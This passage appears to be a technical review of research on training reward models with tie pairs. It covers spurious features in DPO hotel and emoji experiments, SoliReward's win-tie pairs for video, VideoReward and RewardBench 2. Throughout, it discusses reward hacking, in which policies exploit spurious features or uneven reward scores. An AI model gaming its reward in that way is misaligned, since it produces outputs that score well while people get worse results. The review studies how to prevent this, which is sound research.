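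Moya and colleagues also report a spurious gap, which is the accuracy on pairs where the spurious features favour the better response minus the accuracy on pairs where they favour the worse one. Ties reduced it from about 0.7 to 0.45, so the network still relied considerably on the spurious features. How much it relied on them is hard to say because a gap of 0.45 is inconsistent with 70% accuracy on the conflicting pairs. Together, these figures would put accuracy on the other pairs at 115%, so they must come from different test pairs or training runs.

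### Choosing hotels

For the language-model test, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about one billion parameters) to choose the better of two hotels for a traveller. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities. Seven other details, such as the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. They trained the model with DPO on 5,000 win-lose pairs and used 2,000 pairs in each test.

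Each tie was a pair of hotels with nearly equal quality and a randomly chosen winner. In informative ties, one hotel, also chosen at random, got the best values for all seven spurious details and the other got the worst. In non-informative ties, the spurious details followed quality as usual, so they were nearly equal too. Two further runs mixed both kinds of tie.

Ties made up 30% of the training data in every run that used them. The mixing parameter is the share of win-lose pairs, which the paper's table of settings lists as 0.7, but one passage gives it as 0.3.

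| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-lose pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.75% | 84.10% | 81.70% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.40% | 83.40% | 83.20% |
| With informative ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

When the spurious correlation was reversed, training on informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points, compared with 12.7 points for non-informative ties. Informative ties did not reduce accuracy on data like the training set. Both runs added the same number of randomly labeled pairs, so the 9.8-point difference comes from the contrast in spurious features within the informative ties, not from the additional training.

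However, more than half of the gain came without that contrast. Moya and colleagues attribute this part to a weak regularising effect of the random labels and the small differences in quality. The hotel experiment has no run with extra win-lose pairs in place of the ties, so it does not show how much of this part came from training for longer.

When the spurious details were unrelated to quality, the model trained on informative ties beat the one trained on non-informative ties by only one point, a small difference for a test of 2,000 pairs. Removing the correlation may be a better test for weak reliance on the spurious details than reversing it. If a model gives these details a small positive weight, reversing the correlation shrinks the better hotel's lead but usually does not erase it. Random details can differ a lot between two hotels of similar quality, so even a small weight can flip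 the choice. This would also explain why the model trained on informative ties did better with a reversed correlation than with none.

The baseline for the removed correlation is also uncertain. The overall accuracy of 74.00% should be an average of the accuracies for hotel A and hotel B, but it is lower than both (74.48% and 77.81%). If those two are right, the overall accuracy is about 76%, and training on ties improved it by 6 or 7 points instead of 8 or 9.

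In a separate experiment, Moya and colleagues kept the 5,000 win-lose pairs and varied the number of ties. Accuracy under reversed correlation rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% with 10% ties and 86.4% with 50%. The first 11 points took about 560 ties, and the next 11 took about 4,400 more. The standard deviation between runs also fell, from 2.9 to 0.9 points. Each run made one pass through its data, so runs with more ties also trained for longer.

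Planted features do not always do this much harm. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, without ties, on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a planted pattern. In one dataset, correct answers about a document included a date and incorrect ones did not. The higher share often lowered accuracy, but DPO models solved school mathematics problems about as well as before or slightly better. They tested the models' written answers on a broader range of problems and did not reverse the pattern. The hotel test combines a nearly perfect correlation with its reversal, so ties have more to correct than usual.

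### What a single tie contributes

If a few hundred ties produce much of the reduction in a model's reliance on spurious features, developers can save training time by choosing ties well. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) measures this reliance by the spurious energy $E$, the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margin. It estimates each tie's effect by calculating how much $E$ changes when that tie is added to DPO training with a small weight.

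Suppose the two responses of tie $j$ have identical causal features, and their spurious features differ by the vector $d_j$. With $w_s$ as the spurious weights, the model gives the pair a margin of $m_j = \beta\, w_s \cdot d_j$. For a small tie weight, the reduction in $E$ is proportional to the influence of the tie,

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle,$$

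where $N$ is the number of win-lose pairs and $\nabla_s E$ is the gradient of $E$ with respect to the spurious weights. The factor $\tanh(m_j/2)$ is the familiar pull of a tie on its two scores, so a tie with zero margin does nothing.

The expression in angle brackets gives the direction of the effect. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the win-lose pairs resist changes to the spurious weights after the causal weights readjust. If the bracket and the margin have opposite signs, $A_j$ is negative and the tie makes the model rely more on spurious features.

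An invented example shows how a tie can do harm. A model gives length a weight of 0.2 and bullet points a weight of 0.1. In one tie, the first response is longer by 1 unit, but the second has 1.5 units more bullet points, so the model scores the first higher by 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. Training on the tie reduces this gap by both lowering the weight on length and raising the weight on bullet points. Suppose that in the win-lose pairs all features have the same variance, and that length and bullet points each have a correlation of 0.6 with quality but none with each other. Once the quality weight has readjusted, the weight on bullet points rises six times as much as the weight on length falls, and $E$ increases.

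The formula was accurate in a linear simulation with 500 ties in each of five runs. The researchers added one tie at a time, retrained the model and compared the change in $E$ with the prediction. The overall error was 4.2%, and the predicted sign was correct for 99.8% of the ties, including all those with a negative predicted influence.

### Selecting ties by margin

Calculating the influence requires knowledge of the spurious features and an expensive estimate of $K_s$. The margin is much cheaper, because developers only have to run both responses through the trained model and the reference model. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that it is also a good guide under one condition, which is that the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variances and correlations as in the win-lose pairs. The expected influence of a tie with margin $m$ is then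 proportional to

$$m \tanh(m/2),$$

which grows with the size of the margin, whatever its sign. A developer who knows only the margins should therefore choose the ties with the largest absolute margins. These are the pairs of equally good responses that the current model scores most unequally.

The researchers tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. One was a version of the hotel task with a weaker correlation than before. The other used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers. The safe answer always won, and in most training pairs they inserted more blue-diamond emojis into it than into the unsafe one. To make ties, they gave a winning hotel the spurious details of another hotel, or deleted the emojis from a safe answer.

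Each task had 5,000 win-lose pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The researchers trained a model on the win-lose pairs and used its margins to rank the ties. They then trained a new model on the win-lose pairs and the selected ties. The score gap in the table is the root mean square margin between equally good responses that were not used in training or selection.

| Task | Ties added | Correlation reversed | Correlation removed | Score gap |
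|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | None | 30.5% | 73.4% | 5.2 |
| Hotels | 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 2.3 |
| Hotels | 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| Hotels | All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 0.7 |
| Emojis | 500 at random | 59.3% | 77.5% | 2.3 |
| Emojis | 500 with the largest margins | 68.4% | 81.3% | 1.4 |
| Emojis | All 2,000 | 75.5% | 84.0% | 0.8 |

On hotels, 300 ties selected by margin beat 750 selected at random, and on emojis 500 did. The full influence calculation, adapted to language models, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis, so the extra computation brought no clear benefit. These results are averages over three runs. Large margins also did better in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With 500 ties, its accuracy with the correlation reversed was 62.6% against 27.2% on hotels and 71.1% against 63.4% on emojis.

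The last two columns show whether training on ties made the model prefer fewer emojis. That preference would raise accuracy under reversed correlation, but it would not help when emojis carry no information, and it would leave a large score gap. Accuracy rose when emojis carried no information, and the gap shrank, so the ties reduced the model's reliance on emojis rather than reversing its preference. On data like the training set, using the whole pool lowered accuracy on emojis from 96.1% to 92.6%, because emojis still predict the winner there. Accuracy on hotels did not fall.

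Ties worked less well when the researchers added them afterwards, by continuing to train the model that had learned from win-lose pairs alone. Using all 2,000 ties this way raised accuracy on hotels without the correlation from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the score gap grew from 5.2 to 5.7. A reward model like this would rank more pairs correctly but still give equally good responses very different scores, which a policy could exploit. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether ties would prevent reward hacking.

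The selection rule also depends on how the developers made the ties. In these pools the two responses differ only in a known spurious attribute, so a large margin always indicates that the reward model relies on that attribute. If annotators judged two natural responses equal, a large margin may instead mean that they missed a real difference in quality. Selecting the pairs with the largest margins would then concentrate labelling errors in the training data. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties in natural data.

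### From test pairs to optimisation

Except for the simulations and small networks, all these results come from models trained with DPO on artificial attributes. The tests use fixed pairs, and the researchers decide in advance how the spurious features will change. A policy trained with reinforcement learning could exploit features that never varied in the ties. None of the experiments trains a policy against a learned reward model, so they show reduced reliance on spurious features but do not measure over-optimisation.

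The closest test is a toy experiment by Moya and colleagues, who fitted a linear reward model to comparisons among five items and then always chose the item with the highest score. In the win-lose pairs, the spurious feature and one causal feature always changed together and by the same amount, so no amount of this data could separate their effects. The model kept some weight on the spurious feature, and its choices got worse when the correlation disappeared or reversed. When ties made up 25% of the data, that weight fell towards zero and the choices improved. But because the model only chose among five fixed items, its choices could not drift towards responses unlike the training data, as a policy's can.

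## What tie pairs do to the scores of a trained reward model

Developers can measure how a reward model spaces its scores even without knowing which features are spurious. If tie training works as intended, equally good responses should get similar scores, and those scores should stay clearly above the scores of bad responses. SoliReward provides some evidence on whether this happens, as do an earlier video reward model that also learned from ties and a benchmark that tests language reward models on equally correct answers.

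### How SoliReward labels and pairs its videos

Lian and colleagues had annotators judge 250,000 videos from their own company for training and 50,000 from other generators, such as Google's Veo 3, for testing. The videos came from 20,000 prompts. Annotators passed or failed each video on physical plausibility, deformity of the people and objects shown, and how well it matched its prompt.

The researchers drew their 350,000 win-lose and 150,000 win-tie pairs from these verdicts at random across prompts. Win-tie pairs need no extra labelling, since any two passing videos can form one. For example, 100,000 passing videos can form about five billion such pairs.

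SoliReward builds its reward model on InternVL3, an open vision-language model, in versions with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Most reward models compute the score from the network's final layer, but SoliReward adds small attention modules that collect information from several layers.

Lian and colleagues chose pass-or-fail verdicts because they expected annotators to agree on them more often than on comparisons. Five annotators did both tasks on a subset of the data.

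| Task | Raw agreement | Fleiss's κ | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for one video | 77.33% | 0.4925 | 0.4939 |
| Comparison of two videos | 54.67% | 0.3494 | 0.3516 |

Raw agreement exaggerates the difference between the tasks, because annotators agree by chance more often when they have fewer answers to choose from. Fleiss's κ corrects for this. With $P_o$ as the observed agreement and $P_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

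$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

If the raw figures are the observed agreement in this formula, chance agreement was 55% for the verdicts and 30% for the comparisons. Chance agreement on a question with three answers cannot fall below 33%, so the comparison task must have offered at least four answers. After the correction, agreement is still higher for the verdicts (0.49) than for the comparisons (0.35).

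The study was probably small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. When κ and α are computed from the same $n$ labels, $1-\alpha = (1-\kappa)(n-1)/n$. The printed values give an $n$ of roughly 360 for the verdicts and 300 for the comparisons, or about 70 videos and 60 pairs with five annotators each.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the noise in win-tie pairs. Chance agreement of 55% on a pass-or-fail question means annotators passed about two-thirds or about one-third of the videos. If they passed two-thirds, a second annotator would confirm 83% of the passes, and would confirm both videos in 69% of win-tie pairs. If they passed one-third, those rates would be 66% and 44%. Many of the disputed videos may be close to the threshold, where a wrong verdict implies only a small difference in quality.

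### When a shared pass means equal quality

Lian and colleagues' test is whether two videos that both pass are equal or nearly equal in quality, and developers have to apply it to each dimension separately. The paper does not list unsuitable dimensions, but beauty is an obvious candidate. Two videos can both be attractive enough to pass even though nearly everyone would find one more beautiful. If such pairs were labeled as ties, the policy would gain little reward from improving beauty beyond the threshold.

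Even SoliReward's dimensions do not all meet the condition equally well. The guidelines for deformity penalise severe distortions, so a video with a slightly odd hand might pass. Matching the prompt is more clearly a matter of degree, because the criteria include subject, action, colours, background, style and camera movement. A video that gets all of these right is better than one that passes despite a wrong camera movement.

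The test relies on the developer's judgment, but developers could also check it by showing annotators pairs of passing videos from the same prompt and seeing whether they agree on a winner more often than chance. Liu and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, and report that annotators could still tell videos apart when both had received the same rating on a scale from 1 to 5. A pass-or-fail verdict is coarser, so it could hide larger differences.

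Because SoliReward scores one dimension at a time, developers can treat ties differently for each. They could use win-tie pairs for deformity and train a beauty model on direct comparisons, labeling a pair a tie only when annotators see no difference.

### More compact scores, almost the same accuracy

Lian and colleagues compared a reward model trained on win-lose pairs alone with one trained on both win-lose and win-tie pairs. In their histograms, the scores of passing videos are more concentrated at the high end when training includes win-tie pairs. They report no standard deviation for either model, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

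The two models ranked pairs of passing and failing videos almost equally well, with an accuracy of 77.63% without win-tie pairs and 78.27% with them. Elsewhere the paper gives an accuracy of 78.48% for what appears to be the same model trained with win-tie pairs, judging by its identical policy training results. This 0.21-point discrepancy is about a third of the apparent gain of 0.64 points. If the model without ties was trained on only the 350,000 win-lose pairs, it had 30% fewer training pairs, which could by itself account for a small difference.

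Accuracy on win-lose pairs measures how often a passing video scores higher than a failing one. It does not compare two passing videos, so it cannot show whether their scores have become more even. In the earlier example, a failing video scored 0 and two equally good ones scored 3 and 9. Accuracy there is 100%, and it would still be 100% if tie training lowered the 9 to 3.2, so a developer could not use it to choose between the two reward models.

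A better measure would divide the spread of scores among passing videos by the average gap between passing and failing ones. The division matters because shrinking all the scores would also narrow the histogram, even though group normalisation would undo the change. Lian and colleagues report the average gap for the model trained with win-tie pairs but not for the one trained without them.

Concentrated scores can also be a sign of failure. When the researchers replaced their attention modules with a simple layer on the last token, the model for prompt matching gave many videos the same score. On videos from other generators, it put the better video first in only 31.92% of pairs, compared with 60.25% for the full design. Random scores without ties would get about half the pairs right. The simple layer brought the scores of good and bad videos together, whereas win-tie pairs are meant to bring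 only the scores of good videos closer.

### Differences between prompts

A reward model can score passing videos differently because of their prompts. It might score every video of a calm landscape 2 points higher than every video of a gymnast, even when both pass. Win-tie pairs across prompts penalise this offset, but it doesn't affect the policy because GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean score.

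Let $V_b$ be the variance between prompts in the scores of passing videos, and $V_w$ the variance among passing videos from the same prompt. The average squared score difference in a tied pair is

$$2(V_b + V_w)$$

if the videos come from different prompts and $2V_w$ if they come from the same one. Suppose $V_b$ is 3 and $V_w$ is 1, so that the scores have a standard deviation of 2. If tie training removed all the variance between prompts and nothing else, the standard deviation would fall to 1. The histogram would be half as wide, but every advantage in GRPO would be the same as before.

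This is a real possibility with SoliReward's data. With random pairing and passing videos spread evenly over 20,000 prompts, only about eight of the 150,000 win-tie pairs would contain two videos from the same prompt. The remaining pairs still discourage differences within a prompt, because $V_w$ is part of the penalty, but we cannot tell from the histograms how much of the compression comes from each source. The smaller normalised advantages that Lian and colleagues plotted for top-ranked videos are better evidence, since prompt offsets cannot affect them.

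Removing prompt offsets may still improve the reward model itself. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of landscape and gymnastics videos, and 90% of the landscape videos pass but only 20% of the gymnastics videos do. In 73% of random win-lose pairs, a passing landscape video beats a failing gymnastics video, and in 2% a passing gymnastics video beats a failing landscape video. A reward model that used only the subject, and picked at random when both videos had the same subject, would be right 85% of the time. Win-tie pairs between landscape and gymnastics videos counteract this shortcut, and pairing videos from the same prompt would avoid it.

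SoliReward seems to have relied little on such shortcuts. Lian and colleagues trained one model on pairs from the same prompt and another on pairs across prompts, and tested both on the same data. For plausibility and deformity, the same-prompt model was 76.77% accurate on their own videos and the cross-prompt model was 76.74% accurate. On videos from other generators, the figures were 79.22% and 79.54%. Lian and colleagues prefer pairing across prompts because it can also use prompts with only one video.

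### Ties from direct comparisons

Liu and colleagues trained their reward model, VideoReward, on comparisons that included ties between videos of the same prompt. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs, drawn from 108,000 videos by 12 generators, on visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. They could call a pair tied on any of the three.

Liu and colleagues trained one model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and another with the three-outcome Rao-Kupper loss, keeping all other settings the same. The Bradley-Terry model often gave tied videos clearly different scores, so its score differences did not distinguish ties from clear preferences. With the three-outcome loss, score differences clustered near zero for tied pairs and stayed large for clear wins.

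They also measured the effect on a separate benchmark of 26,500 pairs, using two kinds of accuracy. The first leaves out ties and checks whether the preferred video has the higher score. The second includes ties and counts a pair as a predicted tie if its score difference is below a threshold, set to give each model its best result. Shrinking all the scores uniformly would not affect the second accuracy, because the best threshold would shrink with them.

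| Dimension | Ties included: random scores | Ties included: Bradley-Terry | Ties included: three-outcome | Ties excluded: Bradley-Terry | Ties excluded: three-outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47.42% | 52.33% | 60.52% | 77.10% | 76.31% |
| Motion quality | 59.07% | 59.43% | 64.64% | 73.50% | 72.40% |
| Match with text | 37.25% | 53.06% | 53.55% | 71.62% | 72.12% |
| Overall | 41.86% | 61.22% | 61.50% | 72.58% | 73.39% |

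Random scores reach 59% on motion quality because about 59% of those pairs are ties, and with a high enough threshold every pair counts as a tie. The Bradley-Terry model barely beat that, although it ranked 73.5% of the decisive pairs correctly. The three-outcome model gained 5 points on motion quality and 8 on visual quality when ties counted, but did slightly worse on both when ties were excluded. As with SoliReward, a developer who looked only at decisive pairs would have missed the main effect.

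The gains were large only on these two dimensions, which also had the most ties. Gains in text match and overall quality were half a point or less. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of win-tie pairs, because the training data included ties between bad videos and the Rao-Kupper loss requires a larger score lead for winners. Still, the comparison shows that training on ties can improve the relative spacing of scores within a prompt, which SoliReward's histograms cannot show.

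Liu and colleagues warn that, despite VideoReward's more even scores, optimising against it can still produce high scores while people see a marked drop in video quality. They attribute this to the reward function being differentiable, which makes it easier to manipulate. They suggest uncertainty estimates and more data augmentation as possible remedies.

### Equally correct answers in RewardBench 2

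*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests language reward models on 1,865 prompts in six categories. One category, Ties, contains 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where many answers are equally correct beyond dispute. Each comes with several correct and several incorrect answers. The researchers wrote the Ties prompts with help from AI models and checked the answers by hand.

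The Ties score is a weighted combination of two conditions, which the paper describes in words without giving the weights. Let $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest scores among the correct answers, and $w_{\max}$ the highest score among the wrong ones. A natural way to write the conditions is

$$c_{\min} > w_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}.$$

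Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.5, "violet" 2.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap of 1.0 between "violet" and "brown" is smaller than the spread of 1.5 between the correct answers, so it fails the condition on spacing. If "red" scored 2.5 instead, the spread would be 0.5 and the model would meet both conditions. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number would not change either result. Malik and colleagues explain that a policy should get a stronger signal for becoming correct than for settling on one correct answer, which would make its responses less diverse.

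Among the leading models in the 2025 paper, a 70-billion-parameter language model acting as a judge had the highest Ties score, 90.6. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 on Ties, and two smaller models from the same series scored about 67. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 test subjects, still lists the whole benchmark as not saturated.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on win-lose pairs, and some did well on Ties. The best models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both combined. With the combined data, replacing an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the score from 60.6 to 83.1. More varied data and larger models can therefore make scores more even too. None of these models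 was trained on ties, so the experiments cannot show whether tie training would add anything.

Longer training on win-lose pairs sometimes made the scores of equally good answers less even, but the effect seems to depend on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the Ties score of one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 51.7 after one pass through the data to 58.2 after three. At a rate of 0.00002, it fell from 40.3 to 31.1.

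The link between Ties and the usefulness of a reward model is weak so far. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The overall benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the results, but Ties was among the categories with lower correlations. They explain that these tests do not directly measure the skill that Ties measures. The spread of scores among correct answers also matters little when only one response is chosen, because any correct answer earns full marks.

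They also trained policies with PPO against 17 of their reward models, but compared the results only with the overall benchmark score. For five of these models, a reader can use the training settings to match the PPO result to a Ties score reported elsewhere in the paper. All five started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and were trained on the same preference data.

| Learning rate | Passes through the data | Overall score | Ties score | Policy's average test score after PPO |
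|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 59.9 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| 0.000003 | 1 | 60.0 | 51.7 | 59.5 |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 55.6 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| 0.00002 | 3 | 49.8 | 31.1 | 60.2 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, so all five reward models improved it. The two reward models with the lowest Ties scores produced the two best policies, but the differences between the policies are too small to conclude that uneven scores are an advantage. The comparison is also a poor test for reward hacking, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each policy's training. If a policy improved and then declined by exploiting uneven scores, the reported score would come from before the decline.

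## Policy training on video: the direct test of win-tie pairs

Testing whether win-tie pairs protect a policy requires training one policy against a reward model that learned from these pairs and another against a reward model that did not. Lian and colleagues did this with a video generator.

### The experiment

They trained HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model from Tencent, with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image and video generators. HunyuanVideo turns random noise into a video over a series of denoising steps. Its usual sampler always follows the same path from a given starting noise, so training has no probabilities to raise or lower. Methods like DanceGRPO add fresh noise at every step, which gives each step a probability. Training can then make the steps that led to high-scoring videos more likely.

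The policy generated eight videos per prompt, and training lasted at most 500 steps. The reward model scored physical plausibility and the deformity of people and objects. Training used four-second clips at 480 by 480 pixels, while the tests used clips of about five seconds at 640 by 640 pixels. Lian and colleagues list no KL penalty among their settings.

Lian and colleagues evaluated the trained policies with two automatic metrics. Human Fidelity, from the VBench2 benchmark, averages three sub-scores, which cover the anatomy of the people shown, their clothes, and whether they keep the same identity throughout the video. The other is the motion-quality score of VideoReward, the video reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on direct comparisons with ties. Lian and colleagues also trained one policy on this score.

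| Reward model used in training | Human Fidelity | Anatomy | Clothes | Identity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original HunyuanVideo) | 0.8426 | 0.8915 | 0.8905 | 0.7457 | −0.098 |
| VideoReward's motion quality | 0.8695 | 0.9009 | 0.8714 | 0.8361 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward, win-lose pairs only | 0.8693 | 0.9153 | 0.9064 | 0.7861 | 0.172 |
| SoliReward, with win-tie pairs | 0.8999 | 0.9164 | 0.9231 | 0.8601 | 0.330 |
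| SoliReward, three-outcome loss with win-tie and lose-tie pairs | 0.8700 | 0.9254 | 0.8922 | 0.7923 | 0.069 |

Training against the reward model trained with win-tie pairs raised Human Fidelity by 0.057, compared with 0.027 for the win-lose reward model. Motion quality also improved more with win-tie pairs. The two reward models had nearly equal accuracy, which would not have predicted this difference.

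Part of the difference could come from a larger training set, since Lian and colleagues did not train a model with 150,000 extra win-lose pairs in place of the ties. The three-outcome model had the most pairs, 650,000, but its policy was no better than the win-lose policy on Human Fidelity. More data alone therefore does not guarantee a better policy, though the extra pairs in that model were of a different kind.

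### Where the improvement comes from

Win-tie pairs raised the identity score by 0.074, the clothes score by 0.017, and the anatomy score by only 0.001. Human Fidelity is the plain average of the three, so identity accounts for about 80% of its improvement.

Identity also had the most room to improve, because the original HunyuanVideo scored only 0.746 on it. The policy trained on motion quality reached 0.836 on identity, but its score for clothes fell below the original model's, so a policy can improve on identity without rendering people better overall. It could do this by making people move less, since a face is easier to keep stable in a nearly still video. Lian and colleagues do not report how much motion the trained policies' videos contain.

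Anatomy is the sub-score closest to SoliReward's criterion of deformed bodies, and the win-lose reward model had already produced nearly all the improvement in it. The policy trained with that model scored 0.915, up from 0.892 before training. If the policy had been exploiting a spurious feature in a way that deformed bodies, the damage would most likely have shown up in this score.

Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler reward model that lacks SoliReward's additional attention modules. They asked the vision-language model whether a video met the criteria and used its raw output for "yes" as the score.

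| Reward model with "yes" score | Human Fidelity | Anatomy | Clothes | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-lose pairs only | 0.8666 | 0.9154 | 0.9067 | 0.7778 |
| With win-tie pairs | 0.8861 | 0.9312 | 0.9259 | 0.8013 |

Human Fidelity rose by 0.020, about two-thirds of the gain in the main experiment. This time all three sub-scores improved by similar amounts, between 0.016 and 0.024. The second comparison therefore confirms the overall benefit but not the large improvement in identity.

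Neither comparison has repeated runs or error bars. Random variation may be small, because the two policies trained without ties scored within 0.0003 of each other on anatomy and clothes and within 0.01 on identity, although their reward models had different architectures. But the identity scores of the two policies trained with win-tie pairs differ by 0.059, which is nearly as large as the gain from ties in the main experiment. If ties had no effect, both comparisons would still favour them one time in four, so the consistent direction is weak evidence by itself. The size of the gains is more persuasive, but only repeated runs with different random seeds could show how much a policy's score varies.

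The results suggest that ties contributed more than SoliReward's architecture. Adding ties raised Human Fidelity by 0.020 to 0.031. The attention modules raised it by 0.003 over the simpler design with win-lose pairs, and by 0.014 with win-tie pairs. However, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, lists SoliReward among defences against reward hacking and credits its pass-or-fail labels, its pairing across prompts and its attention modules, without mentioning win-tie pairs. Lian and colleagues did not test the labels or the pairing method separately in policy training.

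They also trained a policy to make videos that match the prompt. On the semantic part of the VBench benchmark, its score rose from 0.7334 to 0.7544, compared with 0.7421 for a policy trained on VideoReward's text-match score. This experiment has no version without ties, so it can't show whether win-tie pairs do harm when some passing videos are clearly better than others.

### Ties between failing videos

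The reward model in the last row of the main table was trained on the same win-lose and win-tie pairs, plus 150,000 lose-tie pairs, in which both videos fail. The policy trained with it did about as well as the win-lose policy on Human Fidelity and worse on motion quality. Lian and colleagues think this confirms their objection to lose-tie pairs.

They may be right, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of lose-tie pairs, since this reward model also used the three-outcome loss instead of soft labels. The loss alone could make a considerable difference. With θ = 5, for example, it pulls widely separated tied scores together almost twice as hard as soft labels do, including when both videos pass. Separating the two effects would have required a model trained with the three-outcome loss but no lose-tie pairs, or one trained with soft labels and lose-tie pairs.

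Lose-tie pairs should do the most harm in groups where all eight videos fail, because the policy can then learn only from differences among bad videos. If each video passes independently with a probability of 30%, about 6% of groups contain only failures, and at 10% the share rises to 43%. Lian and colleagues do not report the pass rate of HunyuanVideo during training.

The sub-scores also complicate the conclusion. The policy trained with lose-tie pairs had a higher anatomy score than the one trained with win-tie pairs alone (0.925 against 0.916), even though Lian and colleagues give deformity as their example of a flaw whose severity varies. The lose-tie policy's lower Human Fidelity score comes from the clothes and identity sub-scores.

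### Smaller advantages for the top videos

During policy training, Lian and colleagues ranked the videos in each group and compared the videos' advantages under the two reward models. The win-lose model gave the top-ranked videos larger advantages than the model with win-tie pairs did. They think this supports their argument about outliers.

This measurement is the closest to the proposed mechanism. It supports the idea that more videos share the credit, but not the further claim that gradients became less variable, because group normalisation fixes the mean squared advantage.

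The comparison would be cleaner if both reward models had scored the same videos. In separate training runs, the two policies diverge and produce different groups of videos. A policy with more failures, for example, has a different spread of advantages under any reward model. It would also help to know what the top-ranked videos had in common, because large advantages for them would be useful if they were better than the rest. Lian and colleagues assume that they were of the same quality as other passing videos but do not report a check by human raters.

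### Even scores and a wide gap

The classification term that made SoliReward's policy worse comes from *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project on image and video generation. To help training converge, *RewardDance* added a small cross-entropy term to the Bradley-Terry loss for one version of its reward model. The term treats the preferred image as a "yes" and the rejected one as a "no". Lian and colleagues instead used SoliReward's pass-or-fail verdicts as the labels.

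| Loss | Accuracy | Average gap between passing and failing videos | Human Fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With win-tie pairs | 78.48% | 3.72 | 0.8999 | 0.330 |
| With win-tie pairs and cross-entropy | 78.32% | 2.97 | 0.8826 | 0.115 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 75.99% | 1.75 | no policy trained | no policy trained |

With the extra term, the policy still did better than the win-lose policy on Human Fidelity (0.8826 against 0.8693) but worse on motion quality (0.115 against 0.172). If Lian and colleagues are right that the gap between good and bad videos must stay wide, then giving good videos similar scores through tie training is useful only as long as bad videos score clearly lower.

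In theory, classification need not squeeze the scores into two points, as their explanation assumes. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator passes video $i$. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training gives the video a score of $\log\big(p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$, so a borderline video gets a score in the middle. Now take win-lose pairs built from one verdict per video. Among pairs of videos $i$ and $j$ with different verdicts, $i$ is the winner with probability

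$$\frac{p_i(1-p_j)}{p_i(1-p_j)+p_j(1-p_i)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\right).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore lowest at the same score differences that classification would produce.

The reward margin of 3.0 in Lian and colleagues' settings is a more likely source of the difference. If the loss requires winners to lead by 3, the lead that minimizes it is 4.10 instead of 1.39 for a video that would win 80% of comparisons with another, and 2.32 instead of 0.41 for one that would win 60%. The margin widens small differences almost sixfold and larger ones threefold, which makes subtle distinctions more visible in the scores. Cross-entropy has no margin and would partly undo this widening. GRPO cannot cancel the effect, because the margin changes the relative spacing of the scores and not only their scale. The calculation leaves out the win-tie pairs and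 treats each pair of videos separately, but it fits Lian and colleagues' view that the policy became less sensitive to subtle differences in quality.

The margin and the win-tie pairs may conflict, because the margin stretches small differences in quality while win-tie pairs shrink differences among passing videos. The two can work together if the remaining differences are mostly between passing and failing videos, or if ties mainly remove spurious differences. Lian and colleagues did not vary the margin and the share of ties together, so the best balance is unknown.

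### Better videos or less reward hacking?

After 500 steps, the policy trained with win-tie pairs had the best result on both metrics. We would expect this if ties had reduced reward hacking, but the final scores would look the same whether the win-lose policy had peaked and then declined as it exploited its reward model, or had improved more slowly and was still getting better when training stopped.

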